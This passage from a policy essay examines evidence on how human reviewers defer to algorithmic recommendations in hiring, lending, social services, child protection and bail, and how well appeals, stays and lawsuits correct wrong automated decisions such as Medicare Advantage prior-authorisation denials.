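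The 81-point difference is larger than the effect on any one candidate. Anyone who avoided the unqualified CV had to pick two men from one group and one from the other, so a slight preference was enough to decide which group had the majority. A white candidate's chance of missing the shortlist rose from about 5 per cent when the software favoured his group to about 45 per cent when it favoured the other. This is a difference of about 40 points, and the design allowed at most 50.

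The effect is still very large, but the candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the software without choosing a worse candidate. The experiment doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate because the software did. Reviewers are also least likely to notice bias between equally qualified candidates, because no single shortlist looks wrong.

Participants' accounts of how much they relied on the software were a poor guide to their behaviour. Among those who called the recommendations poor, the preference for white candidates in well-paid jobs still fell by about 45 points when the software favoured the other group. Managers may therefore be sincere but wrong when they tell an employer that a score did not influence them. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

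Professionals followed the software much less often in a European experiment, but its bias still affected their choices. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the experiment, which recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a sum to pay back, and the professionals earned more if the person they picked had done well.

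About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored both. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. If the order of the pair made no difference, swapping the grades would have reduced this to about 45 per cent, an influence of 10 percentage points. Most of the professionals would have earned more by following the model.

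The reviewers followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They slightly favoured women without software but favoured men when they used the generic model. A weak influence can reverse the preference because the original preference was weak too. If reviewers pick the woman in 52 of 100 mixed pairs and the software switches five of those choices to the man, they pick 53 men and 47 women. The fair model reduced the gender bias, but the nationality bias remained.

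Reviewers might also defer selectively, following the system when it confirms a prejudice and overriding it when it doesn't, but the evidence is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in Dutch experiments published in 2023. In one, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not reappear among civil servants, but they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made them unusually careful. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals' own preferences mattered about as much with either model as with none.

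### Caseworkers and a chatbot

In a newer experiment, reported in *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamp rules. Thirty-one answered alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance so that the chatbot's accuracy varied between caseworkers, from 53 to 100 per cent.

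Chatbots improved caseworkers' accuracy on average. Caseworkers who answered alone got 49 per cent of questions right, compared with 57 per cent for those with the least accurate group of chatbots and 76 per cent for those with the most accurate. But wrong suggestions seriously reduced accuracy on the 35 questions that sometimes came with one.

| Correct answers | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
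|---|---|---|---|
| With a wrong suggestion | 30% | 22% | 13% |
| With no suggestion | 75% | 54% | 22% |
| With a correct suggestion | 85% | 79% | 68% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows, which measures the chatbot's influence, is about 55 points in every column. Caseworkers relied on the chatbot just as much for questions most of them could have answered alone. Only four questions were easy, so the first column is imprecise, but the drop from 75 to 30 per cent is hard to dismiss.

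These figures also show how accurate a chatbot must be to avoid making caseworkers' answers worse. On hard questions, 17 per cent is enough, because caseworkers know so little on their own. On easy questions, the chatbot has to be right about 81 per cent of the time. An agency that looks only at a chatbot's average accuracy could introduce one that improves answers about obscure rules but worsens answers about routine ones.

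The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it really was was 0.04, which is close to zero. As a result, they followed bad advice and also rejected good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly.

Gosciak and colleagues made the test harder by asking the caseworkers not to look anything up. Without the policy manual, they had few ways to catch a wrong answer. These caseworkers also advise claimants rather than decide claims. Officials who decide claims specialise more and might do better.

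### Reviewers with evidence of their own

Staff at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of their software's mistakes. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016, the software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 and marked the most worrying calls for "mandatory" investigation. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline one of these investigations. A technical fault sometimes caused the software to show the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had done.

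Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. They investigated calls that should have been marked as mandatory at about the same rate, however low the displayed score was. They were worse at spotting false alarms. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls the software marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. This may be reasonable caution, since missing a child in danger is worse than a needless visit, but the need for a supervisor's approval also encouraged them to investigate.

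The staff took some account of the tool. Before its introduction, they investigated 58 per cent of the calls that it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards 71 per cent.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared different calls with similar scores because they could not show workers the same call with two different scores, so we can't tell exactly how much the wrong scores influenced anyone. The workers may not have noticed that a score was wrong. They had talked to the caller and could consult the county's records, and what they learned may have led them to the right answer anyway. The people in the other experiments had only the CV, the applicant's profile or the question. The Allegheny workers' extra information seems the most likely reason for the better result, although they were also trained for the job and knew that real children were involved.

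If reviewers need evidence, software may be more useful for collecting it than for judging it. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then assessed the interviews and made the hiring decisions. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

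Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) also reports 18 per cent more people starting work and 17 per cent more still there after 30 days. Because both figures rose by more than offers did, recruiters do not seem to have lowered their standards to make the extra offers. Jabarian and Henkel think the AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more relevant information. They did not test whether recruiters would resist a wrong recommendation. Recruiters also needed about twice as long to review the AI's interview notes, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

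Judges have evidence of their own too, including the lawyers' arguments and the person in front of them. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on courts and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, which is consistent with the Dane County result. At least in courts, then, officials are less likely to follow a score automatically than some people fear.

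### When reviewers disagree with the system

An independent reviewer is not necessarily an accurate one. When a system is usually right, even a skilled reviewer can easily make more bad overrides than good ones. Suppose 100 of the lender's 3,000 monthly refusals are mistakes, and a careful officer catches 60 of them. If she also reverses 5 per cent of the 2,900 sound refusals, she makes 145 bad overrides, which is 71 per cent of her total of 205. Whether she does more good than harm depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

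Many reviewers lack the skill to improve on an algorithm's decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in an American city and found that 90 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

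The Dane County trial suggests the opposite. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the software's recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following it in every case would have made them worse, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the software recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for the judge. A stricter cut-off leads to more unnecessary bail even if the risk scores are good, so the trial's result may reflect the threshold as much as the inference.

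A general right to human review doesn't guarantee more accurate decisions, because its effect depends on the reviewer. A lender could record each officer's overrides and send difficult files to those who do well, though it would need many cases to distinguish skill from luck.

Reviewers also respond to explicit recommendations, separately from the prediction. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* separates the two effects by using bail decisions in Kentucky, where some cases came with a recommendation as well as a risk prediction and others did not. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that judges felt safer because a recommendation makes them less liable for a mistake. If the person they release commits a crime, they can say that they followed the official advice.

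A loan officer who sees a score of 0.88 may review a file differently from one who sees "recommend refusal", even though the model is equally confident in both cases. A lender that wants independent judgement could show officers the score without the recommendation.

The effect may also change over time. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. A lender that tests its officers only in the month after it installs a system may therefore have an outdated figure a year later.

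### Green's objection to oversight rules

The American scholar Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also thinks that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. An agency that could not defend a fully automatic system with a high error rate can adopt the same system by promising that an official will check each case. When the system harms someone, the agency can blame the official.

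Michigan's unemployment agency illustrates the danger, since so many of its fraud findings were wrong even when staff had played some part in them.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes a similar criticism about policing. It argues that police forces want general-purpose AI to save analysts' time, but also want analysts to review its work properly, which takes up the time the AI was meant to save. With a specialised tool, such as one that matches number plates, the officer still judges what a match means. A language model that summarises a case file does the analysis itself, so an officer can check the summary properly only by reading the file.

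Green would replace the promise of human oversight with institutional control before an agency adopts a system. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal, and the agency could go ahead only with approval from a democratically accountable body.

This would improve on the current rules, because it puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the system. An experiment with swapped labels can establish whether an officer uses her authority and competence, which a legal test of whether she has them can't. Agencies could often run one with little staff time. If 40 officials each review 50 old files at ten minutes a file, the test takes about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

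But some evidence will have to come from actual use, because staff may behave differently with old files than with a frightened caller on the phone. The encouraging evidence from Allegheny exists only because the tool went wrong while the county was already using it. An agency could start with a limited trial like the one in Dane County, in which the judge saw recommendations for only some hearings.

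Green's test also needs to compare the system with unaided officials. The caseworkers in Los Angeles got about half of their questions wrong without a chatbot. They were poor at catching the chatbot's mistakes, but most claimants would still be better off if their caseworker had a good chatbot. An agency that rejected it because oversight had failed would protect some people from the chatbot's errors but leave more people exposed to the caseworkers' errors. Green's argument is stronger for systems that impose penalties, which an agency can go without, than for systems that help staff give advice.

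His proposal is for governments. A private lender doesn't need voters' approval for its credit model, but a regulator could still require the lender to test its reviewers before claiming they exercise real control.

### Designing better review

Organisations can also try to improve reviewers' judgement, and the best-supported method is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the output. Psychologists call measures like this "cognitive forcing", and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that they reduce over-reliance. Experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, summarised in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), suggest that they work by making people think analytically about the output instead of accepting it by habit. It is less clear that the benefit would last through months of routine files, because an officer who knows that the system's answer is coming may enter whatever she expects it to be.

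If Ben decides before he sees the system's output, the lender can also measure how much the system influences him, without planting false labels. For example, he might provisionally accept 60 of 100 applicants, then switch to refusal in 25 of those cases after seeing the output.

Explanations are a less reliable remedy. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A copy of the payslip beside the income figure would probably help a loan officer more than a paragraph about how the model weighs income.

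The lender can also plant errors by adding some wrong refusals to the officer's queue and counting how many she catches, while making sure that none reaches a real applicant. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that organisations should measure detection, the quality of interventions and the time they take, because having an approval step proves little by itself. Planting errors measures detection directly.

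The lender would need to plant a fair number of errors. If it plants 20 and the officer catches 6, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 12 to 54 per cent. If it plants 100 and she catches 30, the range narrows to between about 21 and 40 per cent. The Los Angeles experiment used fixed wrong suggestions in a similar way and shows that the method can measure deference. It doesn't show that planted errors make reviewers more careful, though people who expect a test may well pay more attention.

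An officer with three minutes per file could be given more time, but there is little direct evidence of how much this helps. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone four minutes, so their study can't show the effect of extra time. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers took about the same time per question with a chatbot (37 seconds) as without one (38 seconds), so the suggestions changed their answers without saving time or prompting extra checks. The Allegheny result suggests that what a reviewer does with the time matters more than the amount. A short phone call to the applicant may achieve more than spending longer rereading the data behind the score.

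The evidence that training helps reviewers is modest at best. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who defied the stereotype, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. The European professionals received an explicit warning about the discriminatory model, yet they followed that model as often as the fair one. This is discouraging for the AI Act, which requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias.

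Patterns such as the racial bias in Wilson and colleagues' experiment show up only when someone compares many files. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore describes oversight in layers. In its medical example, a radiologist corrects individual outputs, a safety officer looks for patterns across patients, and a committee can restrict the system to certain groups. A lender could divide the work similarly by having someone other than the loan officer compare refusals across groups.

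The last method is to protect reviewers who override the system. The EU's Platform Work Directive already protects them from dismissal and discipline. The evidence that this would change their decisions is indirect. If Albright is right that judges followed recommendations partly because doing so was safer, protecting reviewers should lead them to disagree more often. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said that they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, which legal protection against dismissal would not provide. Allegheny's staff, however, declined about a third of the investigations marked as mandatory, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval.

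A lender doesn't need a new law to reduce the pressure on reviewers to agree with the system. Many organisations ask for written reasons only when a reviewer disagrees with the system, which makes agreeing easier. Asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements too would make the effort of agreeing and disagreeing more equal.

The lender would also have to judge overrides fairly. It finds out when an applicant defaults after an officer overrides a refusal, but it never finds out that someone she refused would have repaid. Suppose she overrides 40 refusals of applicants with a score of 0.88, and two of them default. Those two defaults are attributed to her, while the other 38 loans attract no attention. The system would have predicted 4.8 defaults among the 40, so she has probably chosen well, but a manager who counts only the defaults will tell her to stop overriding refusals.

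## Can a later appeal repair a wrong decision?

Reviewers will miss some mistakes, so the law usually lets people complain afterwards. Britain's rules on automated decisions and two of the exceptions to Article 22 of the GDPR rely on this, and American credit law offers a narrower version. In each case the refusal takes effect first, on the assumption that anyone wrongly refused will challenge the decision and win.

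### The arithmetic of appeals

The share of wrong decisions that appeals correct is the share people appeal multiplied by the share of those appeals they win. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants, 10 per cent of them appeal, and 80 per cent of those win. The lender corrects 80 refusals and the other 920 stand. If its appeals staff never made a mistake, it would still correct only 100. If half of the applicants appealed, it would correct 400 at the present success rate. The lender could also spare 80 applicants a wrong refusal, and the need to appeal, by making 8 per cent fewer mistakes in its original decisions.

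An organisation that leaves 92 per cent of its mistakes uncorrected can therefore truthfully report that four in five appeals succeed. It could also raise the success rate by making appeals harder to file. If a longer form puts off everyone except the 20 applicants with the most obvious cases, and all 20 win, the success rate rises to 100 per cent and the number of corrections falls to 20.

The published rate also depends on how many people appeal after the lender rightly refuses them. If 100 such people appeal and lose, the success rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent, although the lender still corrects the same 80 mistakes. To find out how well appeals work, someone has to check the refusals that were never appealed.

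### Denials of care in Medicare Advantage

Investigators have done this for American health insurance. Medicare is the public programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. More than half of those eligible choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a fixed amount for each member. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Some use software to handle these requests, but the figures below cover all denials, whether or not software was involved.

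Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, according to the health policy research organisation KFF (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those appealed, or about 380,000. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million or so. If these were wrong as often as the appealed denials were reversed, insurers wrongly denied another 2.9 million requests, but if people appealed every wrong denial, none of these were wrong.

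The US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, narrowed this range for an earlier year in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). For the report, billing experts and doctors examined 247 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13.3 per cent of the insurers' denials were wrong, because the requests met Medicare's rules. Within three months, the insurers had reversed only about a fifth of these wrong denials (2.8 per cent of all denials), even though every patient in the sample who appealed a wrong denial won.

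Because the sample was small, the true figures could plausibly be from 9 to 19 per cent for wrong denials and from 1 to 6 per cent for those that insurers reversed, so the share they corrected might be well above or below a fifth. Some patients may also have won later. We can't get a newer estimate by comparing KFF's 2024 reversals with these mistakes, because some of those reversals probably followed new documents, and the original denials may have been reasonable without them.

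The same office's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers admissions to skilled nursing facilities, which care for people recovering from illness or surgery. The table compares its results with KFF's, including those for traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself.

| Type of denial | Appeals per 100 denials | Success rate of appeals | Reversals per 100 denials |
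|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5 | 80.7% | 9 |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18 | 95% | 17 |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4 | 28.7% | 2 |

The insurers' trade association, AHIP, objected that the watchdog had ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of such care, according to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*. Those variations may explain why insurers examine these requests closely, but not why they reversed 95 of every 100 denials that were appealed.

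Appeals over long-term care hospitals, which are much more expensive, succeeded only 36 per cent of the time, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. We can't tell from the success rate alone whether insurers were right more often about these hospitals or defended these denials harder because the care was expensive.

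### Disputes over credit reports and scores

Americans seldom dispute their credit reports. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that the national credit bureaus had received about 8 million disputes in 2011, when each bureau held files on more than 200 million people. Even assuming nobody filed twice, at most 4% of people disputed a report that year.

People find many more errors when someone helps them look. In a Federal Trade Commission study, also from 2012, researchers went through credit reports with 1,001 consumers. Of those consumers, 262 found and disputed a possible error that mattered, and 206 got at least one change. That rate of 26 in 100 isn't strictly comparable with the 4 in 100 above, because the study could pick up errors that had accumulated over years. But the gap suggests that many people with a good case don't know they have one. Getting a change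 didn't always help either, since only 129 of the 206 saw their credit score change.

Requests for human review are harder to count in Europe because the GDPR does not require organisations to publish how many they receive. Germany's legislature forecast that few people would contest their credit scores under section 37a, but the right is only weeks old. Britain's regulator asks organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, but like any success rate, that figure is of limited use unless they also record how many people could have asked for a review.

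### Why people don't appeal

In *Administrative Burden* (2018), the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the burdens of dealing with the state into three kinds. Learning costs come from finding out what one is entitled to and how to get it. Compliance costs are the time, money and paperwork required. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and a sense of having no control. All three also apply to appeals, including those against private companies.

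It can be impossible for people to learn what they need to know to appeal. Job applicants can't contest a ranking they have never heard of, and Michigan's unemployment agency sent fraud questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer checked. Even with an accurate reason for a credit denial, such as "length of credit history", an applicant may not be able to tell whether anyone made a mistake.

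The time and effort an appeal takes matter most when the sum at stake is small. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes an insurer that refused a $365 scan of a patient's injured hand and reversed the denial on appeal. Suppose such a patient expects to spend six hours on calls and letters and thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Counting only the money, she expects to gain about $110, or $18 an hour, and may reasonably give up. If she knew her chance was 80 per cent, she would expect about $49 an hour. Insurers could print the success rate of appeals on every denial letter at almost no cost.

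Fear also keeps people from appealing. An employee may worry that her manager will hold a complaint against her, and a benefit claimant may worry that officials will look for other mistakes in her file. Illness can both cause a bad decision and prevent an appeal. Medicare Advantage members have 65 days from the date on the denial notice to ask the insurer to reconsider, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medicare Advantage Rule Limits Reversal of Approved Hospital Stays*. A member who entered hospital on the date of the notice and stayed for eleven weeks would come home 12 days after the deadline and would have to persuade the insurer to accept a late request.

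Such burdens can deter people who have a lot to lose, at least for disability benefits. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found in 2019 that when the US government closed local Social Security offices, the number of people receiving disability benefits nearby fell by 16 per cent. The effect was largest among people with little education and moderately severe conditions. This is evidence against some economists' argument that people who badly need something will go to more trouble to get it, which would imply that those who don't appeal mostly have little to lose. Better letters can reduce the burden. In an experiment with about 35,000 Californians who had failed to claim a tax credit, published in 2015, Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli found that simpler notices led more of them to claim it.

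### Suing over the system

An appeal usually corrects one decision without changing the software that produced it. Some American patients have therefore sued over the software, but they have had trouble proving what it did.

In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, alleging that it had used nH Predict, a program belonging to its subsidiary naviHealth, to deny nursing care. UnitedHealth's lawyer argued that the plaintiffs should have finished Medicare's appeals process first (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Motions Hearing*, 2024). In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but let two contract claims continue, because the insurer's documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. By then, three of the nine named plaintiffs were the estates of patients who had died (U.S.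 District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025).

UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. Its subsidiary Optum called it a guide to the care a patient may need, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that question for later in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), but ordered the company to hand over documents on how the program works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how naviHealth rewarded its staff. The order did not extend to the source code or data. As of 18 September 2026, the Georgetown Litigation Tracker listed no ruling on whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of other patients.

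In a similar case, Humana argued in the *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) that the patients' own successful appeals showed that appealing was not futile. This may be a good legal argument, since the test Humana cites is whether a person has any reasonable prospect of relief, but those successes are weak evidence of how many wrong denials stand. By contrast, the patients suing UnitedHealth allege in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that the insurer makes sure appeals are futile.

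The case against Cigna, another insurer, shows how hard this can be to prove. The plaintiffs allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) that Cigna's doctors used an algorithm called PxDx to deny thousands of claims in bulk without meaningful medical review. The judge let the case proceed but agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Another plaintiff dropped out in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two.

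A patient who appeals has to show only that her treatment met the rules. To sue over the software, she must also show that it affected her claim, and the insurer holds the records. German courts now presume that a credit score affected a refusal when the refusal closely follows the score, and a similar presumption would help American patients.

### Who waits, and who has to prove the case

A later appeal is only one of several remedies. These remedies differ in who bears the loss during the dispute and in what happens to someone who never complains.

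| Remedy | During the dispute | If the person does nothing | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect, then appeal | She goes without | The decision stands | A refused credit card |
| Stay pending review | She keeps what she has | The decision takes effect after the deadline | Subsistence payments and continuing treatment |
| Automatic review of every adverse output | She goes without unless there is also a stay | Someone still checks the decision | Essential benefits for people unlikely to appeal |
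| Repayment later | She goes without | She gets nothing unless the organisation looks for her | Charges that people could afford to pay |

Someone refused a credit card can usually apply elsewhere, and suspending the refusal during an appeal would not give them a card. But if an agency wrongly stops the $200 a week a claimant lives on, and her appeal takes eight weeks, it can repay all $1,600 but cannot undo an eviction in the sixth week. This is why the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that welfare recipients must have a hearing before their payments stop.

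Decisions about health care can be just as urgent. The Inspector General found that one insurer's denial delayed a cancer patient's scan by five weeks. HealthDay's *She Struggled To Get A Lifesaving Drug* (2026) describes Margaret Hvatum, a 70-year-old with an immune disorder who had relied on an expensive medicine for more than a decade. When she changed insurers, the new one refused to pay for it. She missed several weekly doses, developed an infection and spent a night in hospital. We can't be certain that the missed doses caused the infection, but a stay would have let her continue the medicine while the insurer reconsidered. A stay would not have helped the cancer patient, who was still waiting for a scan and needed a fast decision.

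The burden of proof can matter as much as the timing. Suppose an agency demands repayment from 100 people over earnings from five years ago. Sixty owe nothing, but only 20 of those 60 still have their payslips. If claimants must disprove the debt, as under Robodebt, only those 20 win their appeals. If the agency must prove the debt and has no good records, all 60 win, but so do the 40 who owe money. An agency that can ask employers for the missing records should have to do so, because it could then distinguish most of the people who owe money from most of those who don't.

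Automatic review doesn't depend on anyone's persistence. Suppose the lender's 1,000 wrong refusals are among 10,000 in total, and reviewers who check them all catch 40 per cent of the mistakes. They correct 400, compared with 80 through appeals. At 20 minutes a file, the checking takes about 3,300 hours, or more than eight hours for each correction. The reviewers will also reverse some sound refusals. Review on this scale may be too much for credit cards but reasonable for benefits that people need to live on.

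In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the large insurers it covers reversed 67 per cent of the standard denials that Medicare Advantage members appealed in 2025, compared with 47 per cent in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. Neither Medicaid nor the marketplace has automatic outside review. The Inspector General has suggested that insurers take more care when they expect outside review, though the three markets also differ in other ways. The large majority of members who are denied never make the first appeal, so automatic review does not help them.

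Unlike an individual appeal, repayment can help people who never complained. If one successful appeal reveals that a program counts days from the wrong date, the agency can search its records for everyone with the same error, and could then repay all 1,000 people. Legislators could require such a search whenever an appeal exposes a mistake that the software has probably repeated.

### The case against stays

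A stay costs money, and the cost can grow quickly. Suppose a benefits agency can hear 100 appeals a week and receives 100. If the promise of continued payments raises the number received to 130, the queue grows by 30 a week. After a year, a new appellant waits nearly 16 weeks and receives about $3,100 while waiting. The longer wait makes appealing more attractive to people who expect to lose, and it delays hearings for people with good cases.

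If a claimant receives payments during a stay and then loses the appeal, the agency may not be able to recover money already spent on rent. An insurer can't recover a medicine that a patient has injected, and supplying Hvatum's medicine during a twelve-week appeal would cost over $24,000 at the full price of about $8,100 for 28 days. If the agency does insist on repayment, a poor claimant can end up in debt, and some people with good cases will refuse the payments to avoid that risk. A stay could also endanger other people in some cases, such as when a platform suspends a driver it suspects of driving drunk.

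These objections are strongest against stays of unlimited length. If the agency had to decide within four weeks, it would put at most $800 at risk for each claimant and have a reason to hire enough staff to meet the deadline. The legislature could also forgive repayment when a claimant appealed in good faith. The number of people who would appeal only to gain time is uncertain. Medicare Advantage members appeal about one denial in nine, but winning takes effort and most receive nothing while they wait.
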